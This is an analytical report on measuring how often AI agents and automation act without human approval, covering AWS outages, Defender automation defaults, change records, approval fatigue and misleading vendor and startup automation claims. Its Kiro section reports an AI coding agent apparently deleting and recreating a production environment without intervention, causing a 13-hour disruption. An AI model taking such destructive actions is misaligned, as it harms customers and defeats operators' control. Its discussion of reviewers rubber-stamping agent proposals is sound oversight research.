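Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that software keeps the service's hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region up to date. One program, the DNS Planner, monitors the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic to them. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. AWS describes no step at which a person approves a plan.

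On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its older one. The other Enactor, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the plan now in use and left the main address with an empty DNS record.

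The automation could not repair the record. AWS engineers traced the problem to DNS after 50 minutes and restored all the DNS information about an hour and three-quarters later. Effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

Later in the outage, automatic health checks removed working load balancers from service because the network settings of new servers had not fully propagated. Engineers stopped some of these removals by disabling automatic failover, which redirects traffic away from equipment that seems broken.

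These were unapproved actions by conventional automation, and AWS's account mentions no AI model. Requiring a person to approve every DNS update would be impractical, since AWS relies on frequent updates to add capacity and handle hardware failures. The outage also shows the problem with giving every change equal weight. A simple count would treat the deletion that emptied DynamoDB's main record like any routine update, although it cut off every customer who needed a new connection to the service in that region.

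A customer's CloudTrail log would not have contained any of these DNS changes, because AWS made them in its own systems. The share of unapproved actions calculated from customers' logs therefore covers activity in customers' accounts but omits much of the automation that keeps the cloud running.

### Identity without approval

Within a customer's account, sorting the events still leaves a wide range for the unapproved share. In the example with 10,000 changes, suppose nobody individually approved the 4,000 changes by conventional automation. The 500 console changes don't count as unapproved, because a person made them. The other 5,500 could be approved or unapproved, so S is between 40% and 95%.

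Better identity data would narrow the range only slightly. Even if the company learned that agents had made all 2,300 undetermined changes, S could still be anywhere from 40% to 95%, because the company still wouldn't know whether a person had approved each change.

CloudTrail has no standard field for approval. If the customer has configured it, `sourceIdentity` can trace a role session back to the user who first assumed the role. This helps establish who was responsible for the session, but not whether that person approved a particular change. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* says its audit logs are meant to answer "Who did what, where, and when?", which also leaves out approval.

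A company can record approvals in the log, for example by putting an approved ticket's number in the session name. Otherwise, someone has to match each event to an approval kept in another system. If Maria's agent asked her in a chat window before deleting the server, her answer is in the chat program's records. The CloudTrail event looks the same whether she agreed or the agent never asked.

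## Approval records and change tickets

Security analysts often approve actions in the console they use for alerts, while cloud engineers often approve them in a change ticket, a code review or a prompt from an AI agent. These systems can keep approval records that audit logs lack. The records need careful reading because software can also mark an action as approved, and people sometimes approve actions without looking at them.

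### Microsoft Defender's Action center

According to Microsoft's *The Action center*, Defender's Pending tab lists actions that await a decision, and its History tab lists actions that ran. The History tab includes actions the software took alone, actions it proposed and the team approved, and actions analysts started themselves. Customers can view six months of this history and export the results.

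An Action source column shows where each action came from. A "manual device action" might be an analyst isolating a laptop, while an "automated device action" might be Defender quarantining a file. Dividing the number of automated actions by the total could badly overstate the share taken without approval, because Defender can propose an action automatically and then wait for a person to approve it.

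The proposals come from automated investigations. After an alert, Defender examines files, processes and other items on the device and classifies each as malicious, suspicious or not a threat. The next step depends on the automation level, which Defender for Endpoint customers can set separately for each device group. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists five levels, and its *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* explains the result of each verdict.

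| Level | What happens to a malicious file |
|---|---|
| Full | Defender acts at once |
| Semi, all folders | Defender waits for approval |
| Semi, core folders | Defender waits if the file is in an operating system folder, and otherwise acts at once |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Defender acts at once if the file is in a temporary folder, and otherwise waits |
| No automated response | No automated investigation runs |

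At all three semi-automated levels, an action on a file that is only suspicious also waits.

Suppose a company requires approval for Defender's actions in all folders. Defender finds a malicious file and proposes to quarantine it, an analyst clicks Approve, and Defender quarantines the file. The action came from an automated investigation, but a person approved that specific action.

The "Decided by" field separates approved actions from those that nobody approved. Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* explains that, for email, setting this filter to "Automation" returns the removals that ran without approval. This field is more useful than Action source for estimating the unapproved share.

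The word "approved" is no more reliable than "automated" for telling whether a person approved an action. israelcohen (2021) wrote in the Microsoft blog post *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that at the full level an action "will be approved automatically". A later Microsoft roadmap entry describes a feature that approves all pending email actions the software generates. A search for approved actions could therefore return many that no person saw.

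Some rows need further sorting. When a request reaches a device through Defender's API, the source is "live response action", which doesn't show whether a person or a script sent it. That category also includes requests for information about a file, which change nothing. In email, one automatic removal can cover a cluster of up to 10,000 messages, so counting rows and counting messages would give very different shares.

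Pending actions also lapse after seven days, with the same effect as a rejection. This can raise the unapproved share, S, even when the number of automatic actions stays the same. Suppose that in one month Defender quarantines 60 files automatically and proposes to quarantine 40 more. If analysts approve all 40, S is 60%. If they never open the queue, the 40 proposals lapse and S is 100%, because only the 60 automatic actions ran.

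### Defaults that change the share

Customers do not always choose their automation level. Defender for Business, the edition for small and medium-sized companies, comes with full automation, and customers cannot change it. In Defender for Endpoint, the default depends on when the customer joined. Those who joined before 16 August 2020 and never defined device groups got the level that requires approval for every action on a file. Later customers got full automation.

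Microsoft then moved some older customers from semi to full automation too. As israelcohen announced, the change applied from 16 February 2021 to those who had opted in to preview features, but Microsoft kept any level that a customer had set for a device group. If a customer had never changed the setting, the unapproved share of these actions could go from zero to almost 100% overnight without anyone at the company having to decide anything. A manager answering a survey from memory might still have said that AI acts only with approval.

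Microsoft justified the change by arguing that waiting for approval is dangerous. It reported that organisations on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower levels. Some of that difference is almost inevitable, because a file that needs approval stays in place if nobody gives it. The comparison is weak evidence of how much the setting helps, because companies that choose full automation may differ in other ways, such as how much malware reaches them. It also omits how many harmless files each group lost.

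The figure is also old. The 2021 post attributes it to data from "the past year". Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells security services, reports that Microsoft's documentation gave the same figure on 31 August 2026 and still described it as coming from the past year. The documentation also included the automation levels, the defaults and the seven-day limit.

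For email, by contrast, Microsoft's default is to require approval for removals that come from an automated investigation, unless an administrator allows particular types to run without it. But other automatic protections are on by default. Microsoft (2025) gave customers on one email security plan until 6 January 2026 to opt out of a feature that moves malicious Teams chat messages into quarantine. In February, Microsoft also switched on built-in rules that resolve or reclassify some alerts. Those rules would raise a vendor's closure rate but would not change the share of actions taken without human approval.

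In September, Defender for Endpoint stopped running automated investigations as a separate process, according to Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026). Detection and response now happen automatically within its antivirus protection. Email investigations continue as before. Microsoft warns that the change may affect monitoring and reporting, because automated investigations no longer appear as a distinct type. A company that counts these investigations would see its figure for devices fall to zero that month, even if the software quarantined just as many files.

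The notice does not explain whether customers on a semi-automated level can still approve actions. As Everywan points out, it also does not announce the end of the Action center or of pending actions, and an August notice from Microsoft still directs administrators there to check responses involving user accounts. If the antivirus now removes files that used to wait for approval, the unapproved share has risen again without any customer choosing the change.

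### Tickets, code reviews and pipelines

Cloud teams have an older form of approval record, the change ticket. In a policy template from WithPCI, a site about the payment card industry's security standard, the person requesting a change describes it in the ticket, gives the business reason and lists the systems it affects. They also assess the risk, plan the tests and explain how to reverse the change if it fails. A change advisory board then reviews a normal change and decides whether it may go ahead.

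A change ticket is good evidence of specific approval if it records who approved the work, and on which systems, before the work starts. Tickets for standard changes are the exception, because they may be marked "approved" even though nobody made a decision about that particular run.

Many software teams rely on code review instead. A reviewer approves a proposed change to shared code (a pull request) before a pipeline deploys it. The review records the reviewer's name, the time and an identifier for the exact version of the code. If the pipeline records the same identifier when it deploys the code, it is easy to match the deployment to its approval.

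*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the payments company Stripe, which merges more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests each week after human review. The resulting deployments can count as approved even though an agent wrote the code. The 1,300 cannot be compared directly with counts in an audit log, because one merge might change a hundred servers while another might correct a spelling mistake in a comment.

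Automatic deployment can also go beyond what the reviewer saw. If the author adds code after the review, the approval applies to an older version. A pipeline that rebuilds servers every night may install new versions of outside software that nobody at the company has reviewed. An infrastructure tool that applies a small reviewed change may, in the same run, undo a change an engineer made by hand. An analyst who treats everything a pipeline does as approved would miss these unreviewed changes.

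### Audit rules that already require approval

Some companies have to keep approval records. PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, requires "documented change approval by authorized parties" for changes to every system component in production. The rule, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, also calls for a reason for the change, an assessment of its effect on security, and testing. Stanford University IT's policy requires documented approval for each change in an auditor's sample.

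If the auditor draws that sample from the ticket system, every sampled change has a ticket, and a change that software made without one can never appear. A sample from the cloud audit log would include such changes. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the unapproved share is low, unless the auditor sampled from the log. A clean audit may also depend on standard changes, which the WithPCI template accepts as a normal part of compliance.

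The European Union has stricter rules for financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Their change procedures must cover all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings, and must keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. Smaller firms under a simplified regime follow a shorter rule, *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024), which also requires them to record, assess and approve all changes to their IT systems. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, tells firms in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* to approve changes before they go live.

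An engineer who starts an AI agent and then clicks "allow" has given specific approval by the definition used here. But the engineer also requested the work, so the click may not satisfy the independence rule, which separates requesting from approving. A bank could therefore break the rule even if its unapproved share is zero.

Emergency changes, by contrast, can have an approval on record even though they ran without one. The EU rules require firms to have procedures for assessing and approving these changes after implementation. If software isolates a server at 3 a.m. and a manager signs the form at 9 a.m., the firm may have complied fully with the rules, but the software still acted without approval. Only comparing the times in the two records reveals this, so a ticket that names the approver but gives no time is of limited use.

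### Matching changes to approvals

Suppose software made 2,500 changes to a company's cloud systems in one month. For each of these changes, the company looks for a specific approval that came before it.

The company finds an approval record for 1,800 changes. Another 400 are known to have none because they came from autoscalers, playbooks and standard changes, which run without requesting approval. The company cannot match the other 300. A ticket may say only "weekend maintenance", a server may have been renamed, or an agent may have requested approval in a chat whose history is gone.

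S is between 16% (400 / 2,500), if all 300 unmatched changes had approval, and 28% (700 / 2,500), if none did. The records don't show where in that range S falls. A company that dropped the 300 would report 400 / 2,200, or about 18%, which is correct only if the unmatched changes had approval as often as the rest. They probably had it less often, because a change that nobody approved is especially likely to lack a matching ticket.

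Checking a sample would narrow the range. Suppose investigators pick 100 of the 300 at random, talk to the staff involved, search old messages and find that 40 had no approval. Scaling up gives about 120 of the 300, so S would be 520 / 2,500, or 21%. Sampling error would leave a range of roughly 20% to 22%. This works only if people can still establish what happened, which gets harder within weeks.

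The 1,800 matches need checking too. A ticket may approve a server restart at 2:00, and an agent may restart the same server at 2:10 for an unrelated reason. A matching program that looks only at the server and the hour would count both restarts as approved. If 5% of the matches are wrong in this way, 90 more changes ran without approval, and the upper limit rises from 28% to about 32%.

The range also depends on leaving out manual changes. If engineers made another 500 changes by hand and the company includes them, the total is 3,000 and S falls to between 13% and 23%, even though the software's behaviour is the same. The company therefore needs to publish whether its total includes manual changes.

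### When a recorded approval is a real one

Even a perfect match between actions and approval records proves only that someone clicked to approve each action. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post introducing the automatic mode that later became Claude Code's default, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

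The obvious reply is that most of the proposals may have been good. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a program and then sees it propose sensible edits has no reason to refuse. An acceptance rate cannot settle the matter. Let h be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject, and f the share of good proposals that they reject. The acceptance rate is then

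A = 1 − hc − (1 − h)f

The same approval rate, A, can result from good or poor review. Suppose reviewers never reject a good proposal, so f is 0. If 7% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch all of them, A is 93%. If 20% are wrong and reviewers catch only 35% of those, A is still 93%, but 13% of all proposals are both wrong and approved. The 93% figure also covers prompts from all kinds of coding work, so it may not hold for an engineer deciding whether an agent should delete a production database.

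Research on people who supervise machines gives another reason to doubt approval records. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of it, including Bainbridge's analysis of the supervisor's role, experiments on complacency, and studies of drivers whose car asks them to take over. They conclude that a person who watches a competent automated system gets worse at stepping in, and tends to become slow, disengaged and quick to approve. If so, reviewers will pay less attention to a more reliable agent, and may miss its mistakes because they are rare.

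Hsu and colleagues propose judging approvals by how reviewers behave. A company would record how long each approval took, how often reviewers edited or rejected the agent's proposals, and whether the screen named the resource about to change. It would also occasionally insert a clearly wrong proposal, intercept it before it could run, and record whether the reviewer caught it. If the logs showed reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent at a higher level of autonomy, whatever its settings.

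Approval time is the easiest of these to collect, but it can be misleading. An engineer may discuss a change for an hour, then open the prompt and approve it in two seconds. Another may leave the prompt open over lunch and approve the change without reading it. A high rejection rate is also ambiguous because it could reflect careful reviewers or a bad agent. Inserted errors are better evidence because the company knows the right answer and can estimate c directly.

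Even that estimate may be too flattering. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. An agent that misunderstands a system will often explain its plan in terms of the same misunderstanding, and the explanation may persuade the reviewer. Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure the effect. Applied to approvals, it is

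ρ = share of the agent's own mistakes that reviewers miss / share of independently inserted mistakes that they miss

If ρ is 1, reviewers miss inserted errors and the agent's own errors at the same rate, so the inserted errors are representative. If reviewers miss 20% of inserted errors but 60% of the agent's own, ρ is 3. In that case, if 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong, the test predicts that 1% of all proposals will be wrong and approved, when the true figure is 3%. Ghanem presents the framework as a set of hypotheses to test. Measuring ρ requires finding the agent's own mistakes, which takes more work than inserting new ones.

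It is clearer to count recorded decisions and report the evidence about their quality beside the count. Reclassifying hasty approvals as unapproved and publishing only the result would be a mistake, because the result depends on the cut-off. In the example with 2,500 changes, suppose 600 of the 1,800 approvals took less than two seconds. Reclassifying them would raise S from 16–28% to 40–52%, and a cut-off of one second or five would give a different range.

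### The Kiro disruption

In December 2025, part of AWS failed after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make a change. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Standard's summary of that report, the interruption lasted 13 hours, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*.

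Amazon replied publicly the next day and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking customers' spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the disruption but still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

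The two sides also disagree about a second incident. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying that the cause "in both instances" was user error, and that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later replied that the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. Both statements can be true if the second incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

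The deletion counts toward the unapproved share only if nobody allowed it before it ran. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports Amazon's statements that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action" and that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, adds that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes but had its operator's permissions. According to The Decoder, peer review became mandatory only after the incidents.

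These accounts are consistent with at least three versions of events. The engineer may have accepted a prompt for the deletion, perhaps without understanding what it would do, which would count as approval. The engineer may instead have turned the prompts off, so that Kiro made the deletion without approval. Or one person may have approved it while the role's extra permissions let Kiro skip the second sign-off. That would count as approved here, though it would have broken Amazon's own procedure.

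The misconfigured role that Amazon cites explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not who decided to delete it. Amazon may well be right that an engineer with the same role could have made the same mistake by hand. The employee's account, which is about who was making the decisions, is compatible with that.

The audit log would probably not resolve the dispute either, since Kiro reportedly had its operator's permissions. Kiro's session record, including any prompts it showed and the answers it received, would be much more useful, but Amazon's reply did not include it.

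## Why figures from different firms do not compare, and how marketing uses this

Even with complete records, companies' autonomy figures may not be comparable. A company that logged every change and approval could publish a figure of 0.6% or 95.6% for the same day, and both would be true. The example below shows why, using an invented company so that readers can see every number behind the percentages.

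### One company on one day

Suppose an online retailer has its own SOC and rents its servers from a cloud provider. One day, its security tools produce 10,000 detections. Fixed rules suppress 8,000 of them as duplicates or familiar noise, and software groups the other 2,000 into 400 cases of five alerts each. An AI agent closes 240 of the cases with no person involved. It finds nothing wrong and changes nothing in 228 of these, and takes one containment action, such as isolating a laptop, in each of the other 12. Analysts handle the remaining 160 cases, and a person starts or approves each of the 88 actions taken in them.

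On the same day, the retailer's cloud account receives 50,000 requests that change something. Autoscalers and other conventional automation send 47,500. Deployment pipelines send 2,000, all approved by a reviewer. AI agents send 300 that nobody approved, and engineers send the other 200 themselves. The 100 security actions affect laptops and staff accounts outside the cloud, so they are not among the 50,000.

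That afternoon, a survey company calls the retailer's head of security and asks whether AI there ever acts without approval, which it does.

| What the retailer could report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that no person handled | 9,200 / 10,000 | 92% |
| Cases that AI closed alone | 240 / 400 | 60% |
| Response actions without approval | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Cloud changes without approval | 47,800 / 50,000 | 95.6% |
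| The same, leaving out conventional automation | 300 / 2,500 | 12% |
| Unapproved agent changes among all cloud changes | 300 / 50,000 | 0.6% |
| Survey answer | One respondent | Yes |

The two 12% figures match only by coincidence. If one company published "12% autonomous" from the security count and another published it from the cloud count, readers would think the two were equally automated. Pooling the counts doesn't help either, because the 50,000 cloud changes far outnumber the 100 security actions, and the combined share is 95.4%.

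### Units and denominators

The figure drops from 92% to 12% because the unit being counted changes. The 92% counts the 9,200 detections that no person handled. Rules discarded 8,000 of these before the AI saw them, and another 1,140 belonged to cases in which the AI changed nothing. Only 60, less than 1%, belonged to the 12 cases with a containment action, the kind of step that could lock an employee out.

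The 60% depends on how many detections the retailer's rules suppress, which is not an AI setting. Suppose the retailer tightens the rules to suppress 9,000 detections, and the extra 1,000 would have formed 200 of the harmless cases that the AI closes. The AI then closes 40 of the remaining 200 cases, or 20%. If the retailer instead loosens the rules to suppress only 7,000, and the AI closes the 200 extra cases, it closes 440 of 600 cases, or 73%. Under all three settings, 92% of detections are handled without a person, and 12% of response actions run without approval.

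Real companies filter far more heavily than the retailer. Palo Alto Networks' *XSIAM to Revolutionize the SOC* (2022) reports that the company's own SOC reduced nearly 40 billion events a day to an average of eight incidents that needed investigation. A slide in its *The Modern SOC Platform* (2023) shows 36 billion events and 133 alerts, of which software analysed 125 and people analysed eight. Software therefore handled 94% of the alerts, or 99.99999998% of the events. Neither percentage is an unapproved share, because the slide counts analysis, not changes to systems.

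### Weights, approvals and default settings

Counting every cloud change equally lets the autoscaler decide the result. The retailer could instead give each change by a pipeline, an agent or a person a weight of k, and each change by conventional automation a weight of 1. The unapproved share is then

S = (47,500 + 300k) / (47,500 + 2,500k)

With k = 1, S is 95.6%. It falls to 70% with k = 10 and 26% with k = 100, and approaches 12% as k grows. A high k makes sense if the autoscaler only adds and removes identical servers, because those changes are easy to undo. It would be a poor choice for the automation that emptied DynamoDB's DNS record. Two companies could pick different weights for good reasons and publish shares that differ by 50 points.

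The definition of approval can matter even more. If the retailer counts a standing authorisation as approval, someone approved all 47,500 changes that conventional automation made when they set it up, and the cloud figure drops from 95.6% to 0.6%. If the retailer also counts the administrator's decision to give the agents access, the figure drops to zero.

A company can change the security figure just as easily. Suppose the AI proposed 60 of the analysts' 88 actions, and for 30 of those it gave ten minutes' notice and went ahead when nobody objected. A company that treats silence as consent would report that 12% of actions ran without approval. By the definitions used here, those 30 actions also ran without specific approval, so the share is 42%.

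Now suppose that an analyst did approve all 60, and that the vendor changes the default overnight from requiring approval to acting automatically. On Wednesday the same model selects the same responses to the same attacks, but 72% of response actions run without approval. Microsoft has changed such a default for some existing Defender customers, so a jump like this in one vendor's figures need not reflect better AI or greater trust in it.

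### The mix of customers

A vendor's overall figure also depends on who buys its product. If two vendors each sell to small firms with nobody on duty at night and to banks with large security teams, their overall figures can differ because they have different proportions of each type of customer.

| | Unapproved share at small firms | Unapproved share at banks | Actions that come from small firms | Overall share |
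|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 80% | 5% | 90% | 72.5% |
| Vendor B | 85% | 10% | 20% | 25% |

Vendor B's software acts without approval more often than Vendor A's at both small firms and banks, yet its overall share is about a third of Vendor A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A buyer who used the overall shares to choose the more or less autonomous product would choose the wrong one. Customer mix also affects trends, because Vendor A's overall share would fall if it won more banks, even if no customer changed a setting.

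A breakdown by type of customer would solve most of this. None of the vendor figures described earlier comes with one.

### Shares of firms and shares of actions

Because a survey records the retailer only as one "yes", a share of firms puts almost no limit on the share of actions.

*What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, from the research and advisory company Gartner, reports that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. The 17% is consistent with very different shares of changes made by agents without approval. Suppose that 17 of 100 organisations have agents. If all 100 make as many changes as the retailer, and the 17 use agents as it does, the share is about 0.1%. If the 17 are instead large firms that make 1,000 changes each, 900 of them by agents without approval, and the other 83 make 100 each, the share is about 60%.

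Even percentages of firms are not comparable with each other. MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* quotes a Gartner survey in which 42% of cybersecurity leaders said their organisations were piloting or using AI agents to detect and respond to threats. A year later, Gartner put the market penetration of AI SOC agents at 1% to 5%, according to *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations*, a blog post by Dropzone AI, which sells such an agent.

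Nine in ten of those organisations are unlikely to have given up within a year. The 42% includes pilots. Dropzone AI describes the AI SOC agent category as stand-alone systems that work across a customer's tools, which excludes AI built into a single product. Gartner puts that built-in AI in a separate category, "cybersecurity AI assistants", with 20% to 50% penetration. If many of the surveyed leaders had an assistant and called it an agent, the results are broadly consistent.

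In a June 2025 press release, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028 AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, and that 33% of business software applications would include such agents. Neither prediction can be checked against the 17%, because the first is a share of decisions, the second is a share of applications, and the 17% is a share of organisations.

### How marketing picks among the figures

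A marketing department can use these differences to mislead with accurate numbers. The retailer's security vendor would probably choose the 92% or the 60% over the 12%. It could accurately write that AI "closes 60% of cases with no human involvement". Under a headline about stopping attacks, that sentence would suggest that AI responds to most attacks, although 228 of those 240 cases needed no response. Sophos's 52% and Lumu's 45.3% could be misread the same way.

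A vendor can also raise the figure by reporting actions with "no human required", which describes what the software could have done, instead of "no human involved", which describes what happened. If analysts approved all 60 of the AI's proposals unchanged, the vendor could argue that 72 of the day's 100 response actions required no human, although only 12 involved none. The higher figure also relies on hindsight. Approving good proposals has no visible effect, but the retailer only knows they were good because analysts checked them.

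Vendors can also present their best customers as typical. Palo Alto Networks' *The Agentic AI Platform for the Agentic Workforce of the Future* advertises "up to" a 98% reduction in the average time to respond, with 75% less manual work. With enough customers, a high maximum can come from luck alone. Suppose a vendor has 500 customers with 20 cases each, and its AI has an even chance of closing any given case. The chance that a particular customer reaches 16 closures or more is about 0.6%. The chance that at least one of the 500 does is

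1 − (1 − 0.0059)^500 ≈ 95%

The vendor could then truthfully advertise "up to 80% of cases", although its software closes half of them. Real customers also differ for reasons other than luck, which raises the maximum further.

### Agent washing

A vendor can also rename its software. In a 2025 release, Gartner described "agent washing" as rebranding existing products, such as AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed sequences of clicks and keystrokes), without adding substantial agentic capabilities. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling AI agents were "real".

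Gartner's release gives no method for its estimate that 130 of the thousands of vendors are genuine. It does not list the 130, define "genuine" or give the total number of vendors. The genuine share would be 6.5% if there were 2,000 vendors and 2.6% if there were 5,000. The release includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll was about their organisations' investments. Gartner sells advice to technology buyers and vendors, and that business benefits from confusion in the market. The estimate is best read as the opinion of analysts who see many products.

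It is also dated. Anushree Verma, a Gartner analyst, argued in the same release that the models of mid-2025 were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own. A product that was then a relabeled assistant may since have become an agent just because its developer replaced the underlying model.

Gartner has repeated the warning. In May, Gartner (2026) applied the term to supply chain planning software, and its analyst Jan Snoeckx described vendors relabelling conventional automation as agentic. In a June report on security, according to Dropzone AI, Gartner cautions buyers four times about various kinds of "washing" and observes that many features sold as AI agents are really assistants. Dropzone AI has an interest in passing this on, since Gartner lists it among the sample vendors of AI SOC agents. In an October 2025 note distributed by the security company Sangfor, Gartner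 calls the claimed benefits of AI SOC agents "mostly unproven". Gartner drew on hundreds of interactions with organisations considering or evaluating such products, but also on vendors' demonstrations and customer case studies, so some of its evidence came from the companies selling them.

Renaming an assistant distorts the figures differently from renaming a script. An assistant that only gives advice takes no actions, so calling it an agent leaves S unchanged but increases the number of firms that tell a survey they have agents. Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations* suggests that this may already happen, since executives and managers report above-average use of every type of AI, perhaps because they are more susceptible to "AI-washing" than the staff who work with the tools.

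A script, by contrast, does act. If vendors relabelled the retailer's autoscalers and all its other conventional automation as "agents", S would stay at 95.6%, but unapproved changes by AI agents would appear to rise from 0.6% of the total to 95.6%, even though only the labels had changed.

Palo Alto Networks' Cortex AgentiX shows how hard it can be to separate AI agents from older automation. Palo Alto Networks (2025) launched the platform that October as the next generation of Cortex XSOAR, its older product for running playbooks. The trade site Techzine wrote that the company had put this somewhat outdated type of product in "a new, agentic guise". If the new agents work as described, this isn't agent washing by Gartner's definition, because the company added them to what the older product did. But Palo Alto Networks' *Release Highlights* (2026) says the product merges rule-based automation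 with AI agents, so a count of AgentiX's actions would combine those run by fixed scripts with those chosen by a model.

The company's product page for the platform says the agents' training draws on 1.2 billion playbook executions from over a decade of security automation. Elsewhere, the company credits its agents and playbooks with more than 1.2 billion automated actions a year. It seems more likely that the company has described one statistic in two ways, because the periods differ and one playbook usually contains several actions, though the figures could both be right by coincidence. If the statistic originally counted playbook runs, most of the actions behind it are conventional automation.

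### Claims that US authorities have tested

Outside security, US authorities have compared some automation rates with internal records. The clearest example is Presto Automation, which sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at restaurant drive-throughs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, set out its findings in a January 2025 order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*.

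Presto told investors that its system had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants and consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It used the two terms interchangeably. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it also claimed that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking.

The rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order could count as "non-intervention" even if a worker outside the restaurant had typed it in. In the original version of Presto's own technology, speech recognition turned the customer's words into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

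Presto had also presented its best sites as typical. In December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, it disclosed that the average non-intervention rate across restaurants using its own technology was 85%, and that only certain locations reached 95%. Off-site workers were entering every order at most of those restaurants.

The rates for the largest customer had a further weakness because they relied on data that Presto did not verify. The data came from the outside supplier whose technology those restaurants used. According to the SEC, Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help the supplier's system needed. A company that resells a security product and repeats the developer's percentages could easily be in the same position.

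In October 2022, a senior executive at Presto told colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers because the term implied that nobody was supervising, and others then discussed which term would be better. A few months later, another executive objected that investors were hearing about accuracy above 95% without learning that people processed all the orders.

Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to a cease-and-desist order. The D&O Diary, a blog on corporate liability, notes that the SEC imposed no civil penalty, and the order says the SEC took Presto's financial condition into account. By then a group of investors had bought the company's assets. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the business kept its team, its customers and Presto Voice under a new name.

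The case against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, involves a much wider alleged gap. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In February 2020, a prospective investor asked how often a human had to get involved, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025). Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

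Saniger's answer of 93% to 97% would have been hard to use even if the automation had worked. The investor had asked a precise question about current practice, but Saniger excluded failures such as declined cards and out-of-stock items, and assumed that Nate's users fairly represented "the entire world". His figure was therefore an estimate for a hypothetical group of customers, with a different denominator from the one the investor had asked about.

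The SEC also alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave them a list of potential investors whose orders they should complete promptly. From autumn 2021, Nate processed a significant portion of orders with automated "bots", but these could handle only the websites Nate had trained them for. An automation rate from that period would have been well above zero but would not have measured the AI that Saniger had described.

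In a parallel criminal case, prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with securities and wire fraud. Their announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing Nate's automation rate. Nate, which raised more than $40 million, no longer exists.

These are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test* (2026), a June survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November. The SEC's civil case was at an early stage because officials had to serve the papers in Spain. Quinn Emanuel describes the matter as the first over AI disclosures to proceed toward trial instead of settling,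 so courts have yet to decide how far liability for such claims extends.

### What follows for security vendors

Neither case is evidence that security vendors invent their figures. Authorities investigate companies they already suspect, so their cases can't show how common false claims are in any industry. Many security companies also lack the reason Presto and Nate had to hide their workers. Sophos, for example, sells its analysts' attention as part of the service.

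Security customers can check more than Nate's investors could. An investor who bought something through the app saw only that the purchase had gone through. A company that uses Microsoft Defender can check the records in its own Action center, although they are imperfect.

The way Presto's rate misled people does carry over. "Without intervention" was accurate only for the restaurant's staff, because other people did intervene. A managed security service could mislead in the same way. If the retailer handed its 160 remaining cases to an outside provider, the provider could report that 100% of cases closed "without any work by your team", even though its own analysts handled 40% of them. The retailer would get the service it paid for, but the 100% would be worthless as evidence about automation.

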